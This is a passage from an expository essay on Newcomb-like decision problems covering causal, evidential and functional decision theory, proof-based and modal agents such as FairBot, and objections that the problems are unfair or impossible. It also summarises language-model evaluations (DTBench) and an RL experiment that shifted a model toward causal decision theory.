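The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Standard methods assume that the environment responds to the agent's acts and not to its policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) treat Newcomb's problem as an environment that depends on the policy. Their agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. They report that it finds the optimal strategy and outperforms classical agents. The hypotheses must also allow the reward to vary with the policy. Caution alone would not explain the result, because the pessimistic version of CDT that refuses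 the Adversarial Offer still takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

### Agents that act on proofs

An agent that knows its own code and the world program can choose an act by looking for proofs. It goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest. For each payoff and each act, it looks for a proof that if agent() returns the act, then world() returns the payoff. It performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

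In Newcomb's problem, the agent first looks for a proof that if it takes some action, it receives $1,001,000. It could get one only by proving that it will not take both boxes, because a conditional statement with a false "if" clause counts as true. But it would then take both boxes, and its axioms would have proved a falsehood. Sound axioms therefore give no proof for $1,001,000. There is a short proof for $1,000,000. If agent() returns "one box", both calls return it, so box B is full and the agent receives its contents. The agent finds this proof and takes one box.

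The order in which an agent searches for proofs matters. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and it acts as soon as it has proved some payoff for each act. It might prove that taking the $5 brings $5 and that taking the $10 brings nothing. It would then take the $5, and the claim about the $10 would be true because the agent never takes the $10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove these claims because proving them would make them true, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10, much as the agent at Troll Bridge ends up not crossing. An agent that starts its search from the highest payoff avoids this.

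Löb's theorem also allows programs to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues refer to a 2014 paper on this by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and others, *Program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma via Löb's theorem*. Two programs read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in its opponent's code would make it defect. A program known as FairBot instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

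1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If S has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates. Both then cooperate, so S is true.
3. Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough to prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, S therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two FairBots can have different authors and share no code. If arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely exploit that program. A variant called PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with FairBot and itself. It needs slightly stronger axioms for the second proof, because FairBot defects against a defector only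 if arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

One can work out encounters between programs mechanically in provability logic, a formal language with a symbol for "it is provable that". These programs, often called modal agents, cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, as FDT recommends, without any measure of similarity. But they need access to each other's code and, in the simplest models, unlimited time to search for proofs, so they offer little guidance to two people who merely think alike.

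### Optimal play and evil problems

Fallenstein also studied whether proof-based agents get the best available payoff. In some problems, the payoff provably depends only on the act, so any two programs that perform the same act receive the same amount. A proof-based agent with strong enough axioms plays optimally in every such problem in provability logic. For each act, there is a one-line program that always performs it. The amount that program would receive is a mathematical fact, which arithmetic can prove with enough added axioms, each stating that the system so far is consistent. Since only the act matters, the agent can prove that it would receive the same amount for performing that act. It therefore finds a proof for the highest payoff and performs the act that brings it.

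Different problems require axioms of different strength, and no single agent plays optimally in all of them. For any agent T, one can construct an "evil" problem with two buttons, in which a player wins $1,000,000 by pressing the button that T would not press in that same problem. T wins nothing whichever button it presses, but a one-line program that always presses the button T doesn't press wins the $1,000,000. The problem is fair in the usual sense, because T's choice is a fixed fact and a player's payoff depends only on which button the player presses.

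The two results are compatible. An agent with stronger axioms can prove which button T presses and press the other one. T can't use the same proof, because if it proved that it would press the left button, it would press the right one. But someone can construct an evil problem for the agent with stronger axioms too. Since every agent of this kind has such a problem, a single loss in a problem built around a particular agent is weak evidence against its decision theory.

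### Questions for language models

Newcomb-like problems can also be written as test questions with a scoring rule. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of them for language models, now called DTBench. Some questions test capability, for example by asking what CDT or EDT recommends in a given case. These have agreed answers, so a model can score well on them regardless of which theory it favors. Others ask about the model's own attitude, such as what it would do or which theory it finds more convincing, and have no agreed answer.

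Answers to some attitude questions are hard to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes a question in which an AI assistant notices that a learning program will make an agent behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a model could answer "No" without favouring CDT, on the grounds that the assistant has no duty to warn.

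According to the forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the 2024 study found that models with better decision-theoretic and general capabilities were more likely to one-box. When Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.7 in 2026, it similarly found that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT", as quoted by Kundu and colleagues. This doesn't show that the models prefer EDT to FDT, because the two agree on most of the questions. The forum post's title indicates that the models tested there one-box and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which fits FDT, or EDT with the tickle defence.

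Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Sixteen were hard to interpret. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the other 17, so a preference for FDT explains few of those disagreements. In one of the 13, a disguised smoking lesion problem, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a newer experiment, in which training changed a model's attitudes. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the dilemma. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and the other player scored −1. For each version, the researchers sampled 16 responses, graded each by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.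 If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator averages about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so training favours defection, even though a group of cooperators would score higher than a group of defectors. The grading formula compares acts while holding everyone else's act fixed, as CDT does.

After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench whose answers can be scored as EDT or CDT, 24 moved from the EDT answer to the CDT answer and two moved the other way. Before training, Kimi did not call cooperation with a twin irrational in any of 20 attempts, and afterwards it did so 18 times. The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on twin dilemmas directly. They expect the pressure toward CDT to be weaker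 and noisier in more general training with several agents, but they have no good estimate of its size.

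## Objections that the problems are unfair, impossible or underspecified

One-boxers usually end up much richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce accept this, but they blame the problem rather than CDT because they think the predictor rewards irrationality.

### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize Joyce's argument as relying on an analogy with the smoking lesion problem. If one-boxing is as irrational as refraining from smoking in that problem, then the fact that a two-boxer has met someone who punishes rational dispositions is no reason to think less of her.

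For any bad decision theory, someone can construct a problem that rewards it. "Alphabetical decision theory" tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It usually gives terrible advice, but its followers would do very well if a predictor paid them and punished everyone else. A causal decision theorist can argue that one-boxers' winnings are no better evidence for one-boxing than these winnings are for alphabetical decision theory.

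Yudkowsky and Soares reply that alphabetical decision theory fails in most other problems, so we already know it is bad. We can't assume that FDT is bad, since whether one-boxing is rational is in dispute. They also reply that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what he expects them to do. A CDT agent who predictably took one box would get the million too.

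The second reply shows that the predictor doesn't discriminate against CDT agents, but not that one-boxing is rational. Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to anyone he expects to burn $1,000 the next day. He doesn't care how people decide, yet a causal decision theorist will still think it foolish to burn the $1,000 after he has paid, just as she thinks it foolish to leave $1,000 in a box.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. They admit that their definition of fairness is informal, and they describe a game that is difficult for the definition to handle.

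In a simple version, a player faces two buttons and wins by pressing the one that a copy of an FDT agent doesn't press. This works like the "evil" problems for proof-based agents. The game looks fair because only the player's act matters, but an FDT agent always presses the same button as her copy and loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing how an FDT agent does against a copy of an FDT agent with how a CDT agent does against a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to translate a problem from one theory to another. FDT's defenders made a similar change to Procreation by having the father follow the same theory as his daughter.

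A requirement that a problem's rules refer only to "the player", and never to a particular agent, would be easy to evade. Newcomb's problem would meet it, since the predictor models whoever is playing. But the button game could meet it too, if its rules described the copy as a long calculation without mentioning FDT.

### Whether the situation could arise

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977), J. L. Mackie argued that no conceivable situation has all the features that readers naturally take Newcomb's problem to have. The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes his remark that the situation "simply cannot occur" and concludes that anyone who thinks she is in it should reconsider. If this is right, neither one-boxing nor two-boxing can be the correct answer, because the situation is impossible.

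Others make the weaker claim that nobody will ever face the problem. Even Ahmed, who defends EDT, calls the problem science fiction when the predictor is only 90% accurate. In 2018 Bermúdez examined several supposed real-life examples and rejected them all. He said that anyone who thinks the problem should change our view of EDT needs to describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could arrive at the probabilities it requires.

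A related worry is that a predictable agent isn't free. Mackie thought it idle to ask what an agent should do if her character already determines her choice, though less idle if it only makes one choice likely. Neal requires only that participants be free in the ordinary sense, able to reconsider and reach a different conclusion. This doesn't require indeterminism, and people predict one another's choices all the time and still regard them as choices. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that whatever property the predictor relies on may force a person's choice. Neal answers that such a choice would be involuntary whether or not anyone used the property to predict it.

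### A predictor who works from statistics

Neal takes up Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor who could exist today. He first sets out what a genuine Newcomb problem requires. The most important conditions are:

1. The predictor fills the boxes before the participant deliberates, and she then has plenty of time to think.
2. He is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both.
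3. Participants know how accurate he is and have good evidence for it.
4. Given a participant's choice, nothing else she knows about herself changes the probability that he predicted it correctly.
5. She cares only about the money and will play only once.

The participants must also include both one-boxers and two-boxers, and some people who think carefully. They can't all be perfectly rational, because then they would all make the same choice and predicting it would be trivial.

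The predictor needs only to sort people into groups that tend to choose differently. He might use their education, height, place of birth and brain volume. In one of Neal's examples there are two groups, shown here for 1,000 people:

| Group | Would take one box | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
| First group, 800 people | 40 | 760 |
| Second group, 200 people | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts two-boxing for the first group and one-boxing for the second, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make these rates equal by also forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first group. He then correctly predicts 77% of each, well above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

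Collecting the data would take some dishonesty, since people may not do what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. The predictor has to convince a sample of people that they are facing the real problem, perhaps by bribing others to testify to his accuracy, and watch what they choose. If their choices don't allow the accuracy he announced, he announces a lower figure to a new sample. Once the announced accuracy matches the accuracy their choices allow, he can run the real problem and tell later participants the truth.

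Neal also discusses an experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session, and gave impressive figures for its accuracy. The program didn't exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. The rule would probably do worse on new people, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 participants. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

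The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Neal criticizes a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that her opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

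The contestant knows both her group and how its members choose. If she didn't know which group she was in, the fourth condition could hold even if she knew how each group tends to choose and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. If she knew her group but had no idea how its members choose, the condition could still hold approximately. In one of Neal's models, the predictor is 70% accurate and the two groups contain 60% and 40% of the population. A contestant who knows her group but not how its members choose should think the predictor is 73% likely to be right about her if she is in the larger group and 66% likely if she is in the smaller one.

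Real participants also know a lot about themselves that the predictor doesn't. A participant who has just thought of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that the predictor's statistics apply to her. Neal accepts that only an experiment could show whether the fourth condition would hold in practice, and that nobody is likely to run one. But he describes a case in detail and explains where the probabilities come from, which is most of what Bermúdez asked for. He has not refuted Mackie, who had a highly accurate predictor in mind.

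### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor there is 80% accurate, and nobody knows whether he uses church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant who reaches for both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty. But if she knew exactly how her background had influenced both her choice and the predictor's data, she would take both boxes, whatever that influence was. Neal concludes that she should also take both when she doesn't know how her background influenced them.

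Ahmed rejects this kind of inference. The agent's choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the explanation, so he thinks she faces different problems before and after learning it, and can rationally choose differently in them. Assuming otherwise means assuming that evidence without causal influence doesn't matter, which EDT denies.

Neal tries to make the causal view more compelling with an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, which he also compares to the prisoner's dilemma. The predictor fills every opaque box in Toronto if most adults there would one-box, and participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. If a typical participant starts out thinking these equally likely and takes one box, she should be 80% confident that the share is 80% and her box is full. An EDT agent therefore expects $800,000 from taking one box and $201,000 from taking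 both. Yet every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents.

Some elections come close to being real cases of this kind. Suppose a proposal passes only if more than half of all eligible voters vote for it. A selfish supporter has almost no chance of changing the result, but her decision to vote is evidence that people like her will vote too. Ahmed thinks EDT can recommend voting for this reason.

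Neal answers with a case that needs no predictor. A voter who is both tolerant and conscientious supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. If her decision is evidence only about how many conscientious people will vote, then EDT recommends that she stay at home, even if voting is no burden to her, for the strange reason that voting would be bad news for her side.

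### A predictor who simulates thought

Neal doesn't think statistics could ever make a predictor 99.99% accurate, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such choices, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail. As with Newcomb insurance, Neal assumes that the simulation would be conscious and that the participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

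Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 if she is real and puts $1,000,000 in the real person's box if she is simulated. If a CDT agent thinks the two are equally likely and wants the real person to do well either way, her expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT therefore agrees with EDT here, and the strong intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect no longer counts against CDT.

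Neal's argument that a CDT agent should take one box because she might be the simulation depends on her caring about the real person. A simulated participant who cared only about her own fate would have nothing at stake, so a selfish CDT agent would choose as if she were real and take both boxes. Neal finds that indifference bizarre, given how alike the two people are, but agents in the standard problem are selfish. His argument also fails if an accurate simulation needn't be conscious. In that case, he would treat the simulation like a statistical forecast and take both boxes.

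If the argument works, it also leaves few cases in which FDT and CDT disagree. When the predictor uses statistics about other people, he has no model of the participant's decision procedure, so FDT may well recommend taking both boxes. When he simulates her, CDT already recommends taking one box. Neal allows that there may be cases in between, where the model is accurate but not conscious. Programs that prove things about each other's code seem to be an example, and FDT and CDT still disagree about them.

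It isn't clear that anyone could simulate a human being this well. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and Neal suspects that even a very good simulation would sometimes choose differently from the original. Software is much easier to copy, so a predictor could run an exact duplicate of an artificial agent, in the same artificial surroundings, on a faster computer. Mackie's objection has little force in that case, but Neal regards the case as a different problem from the one about people and doesn't assume that both have the same answer.

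### What 99% accuracy leaves open

Even if the situation is possible, the usual description may leave out something that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their predictor has been correct 99% of the time. Isaac Levi pointed out in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) that a predictor's overall accuracy doesn't determine its accuracy for each choice.

Suppose 9,900 out of 10,000 people take both boxes and 100 take only one. A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is correct for 99% of them, and so is a predictor who is 99% accurate within each group.

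| | Always forecasts two-boxing | 99% accurate about each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| One-boxers who find the million | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Two-boxers who find the million | 0 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| One-boxers' average | $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers' average | $1,000 | $11,000 |

In the first column, the opaque box is always empty, so a participant's choice is no evidence about its contents and an EDT agent takes both boxes. Lewis's rule gives the same result, because the predictor is right about 100% of two-boxers and 0% of one-boxers, and the average of 50% is below the 50.05% needed for one-boxing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker at first understood the problem this way. When he heard that the predictor was 90% accurate, he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes and that the predictor could forecast two-boxing for everyone.

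Levi concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution. But stating the predictor's accuracy separately for each choice, as Neal's second condition does, supplies the missing information, and most writers who calculate expected payoffs already assume these separate accuracies. The murder lesion problem has a more serious gap, because FDT can give opposite advice depending on how the missing details are filled in.

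No predictor could be right more than half the time, either, if everyone chose by tossing a fair coin that nobody could foresee. Nozick dealt with this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random. Neal compares that rule to penalizing participants who use logarithms, but thinks it hardly matters here, since the usual arguments give nobody a reason to randomize.

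### Two games in one story

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the predictor's guess. The probability of any combination of the two can be written in either of these ways:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

A player called Fearful uses the first form. The predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), which is how well his guesses match her choices, and she controls P(*y*). If he predicts perfectly, she does best to take one box and receive $1,000,000. A player called Realist uses the second form. The predictor controls P(*g*), and she controls P(*y* | *g*), which can take any value that is the same for both guesses. She does best to take both boxes.

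Nobody can play both games at once. If Realist takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the predictor guesses, the guess can't always match her choice. She has therefore reduced the predictor's accuracy, which Fearful thought was beyond the player's control. The same conflict arises with almost any predictor who does better than chance. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant, and that the paradox disappears once we specify which game the player is in.

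Neal answers that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the main feature of Newcomb's problem. The predictor has no skill if his guess is independent of the choice. A causal decision theorist doesn't need to believe they are independent. She can accept that most people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, just as a smoker with the lesion can accept that most smokers get cancer. She ignores the correlation when she compares her acts because she thinks it gives her no influence over what is in the box. Neal seems right. A fuller description of the game would not end the disagreement, because both sides can already agree on all the probabilities.

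Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue that a hidden regress makes Newcomb's problem ill-formed. The player's circumstances include a prediction, and that prediction is about a choice made in those same circumstances. But a short program can represent the problem by calling the agent's procedure once for the forecast and once for the act. The program halts as long as the agent's procedure does, which is a good reason to doubt that the regress is harmful.

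### Which agents to compare

Defenders of one-boxing often treat winnings as a test that doesn't depend on anyone's theory. Neal's two groups show why it does. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second group and 13.9% of the first, the average payoffs are:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
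| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers in each group, but one-boxers get far more overall because most of them are in the group whose boxes are always full. Both EDT and CDT agents can count the money correctly and still disagree about which rows matter. An EDT agent who doesn't know her group will look at the last row, since it shows what people who choose as she does can expect. A CDT agent will look at the first two rows, since her choice can't change her group.

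Yudkowsky and Soares compare the average winnings of agents who follow different theories, which gives yet another answer. If CDT and EDT agents were equally common in both groups, and the predictor kept his old data, the CDT agents would average $1,000 more. Sjölander's measure gives the same result, because teaching people CDT would not change which group they belong to.

A commenter on the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* once thought Newcomb's problem was "a contrived trick to punish CDT", but later decided that the best decision theory is the one that wins in as many realistic scenarios as possible. Neal's scenario is realistic by the standards of this literature, but CDT and EDT agents would still disagree about who wins in it.
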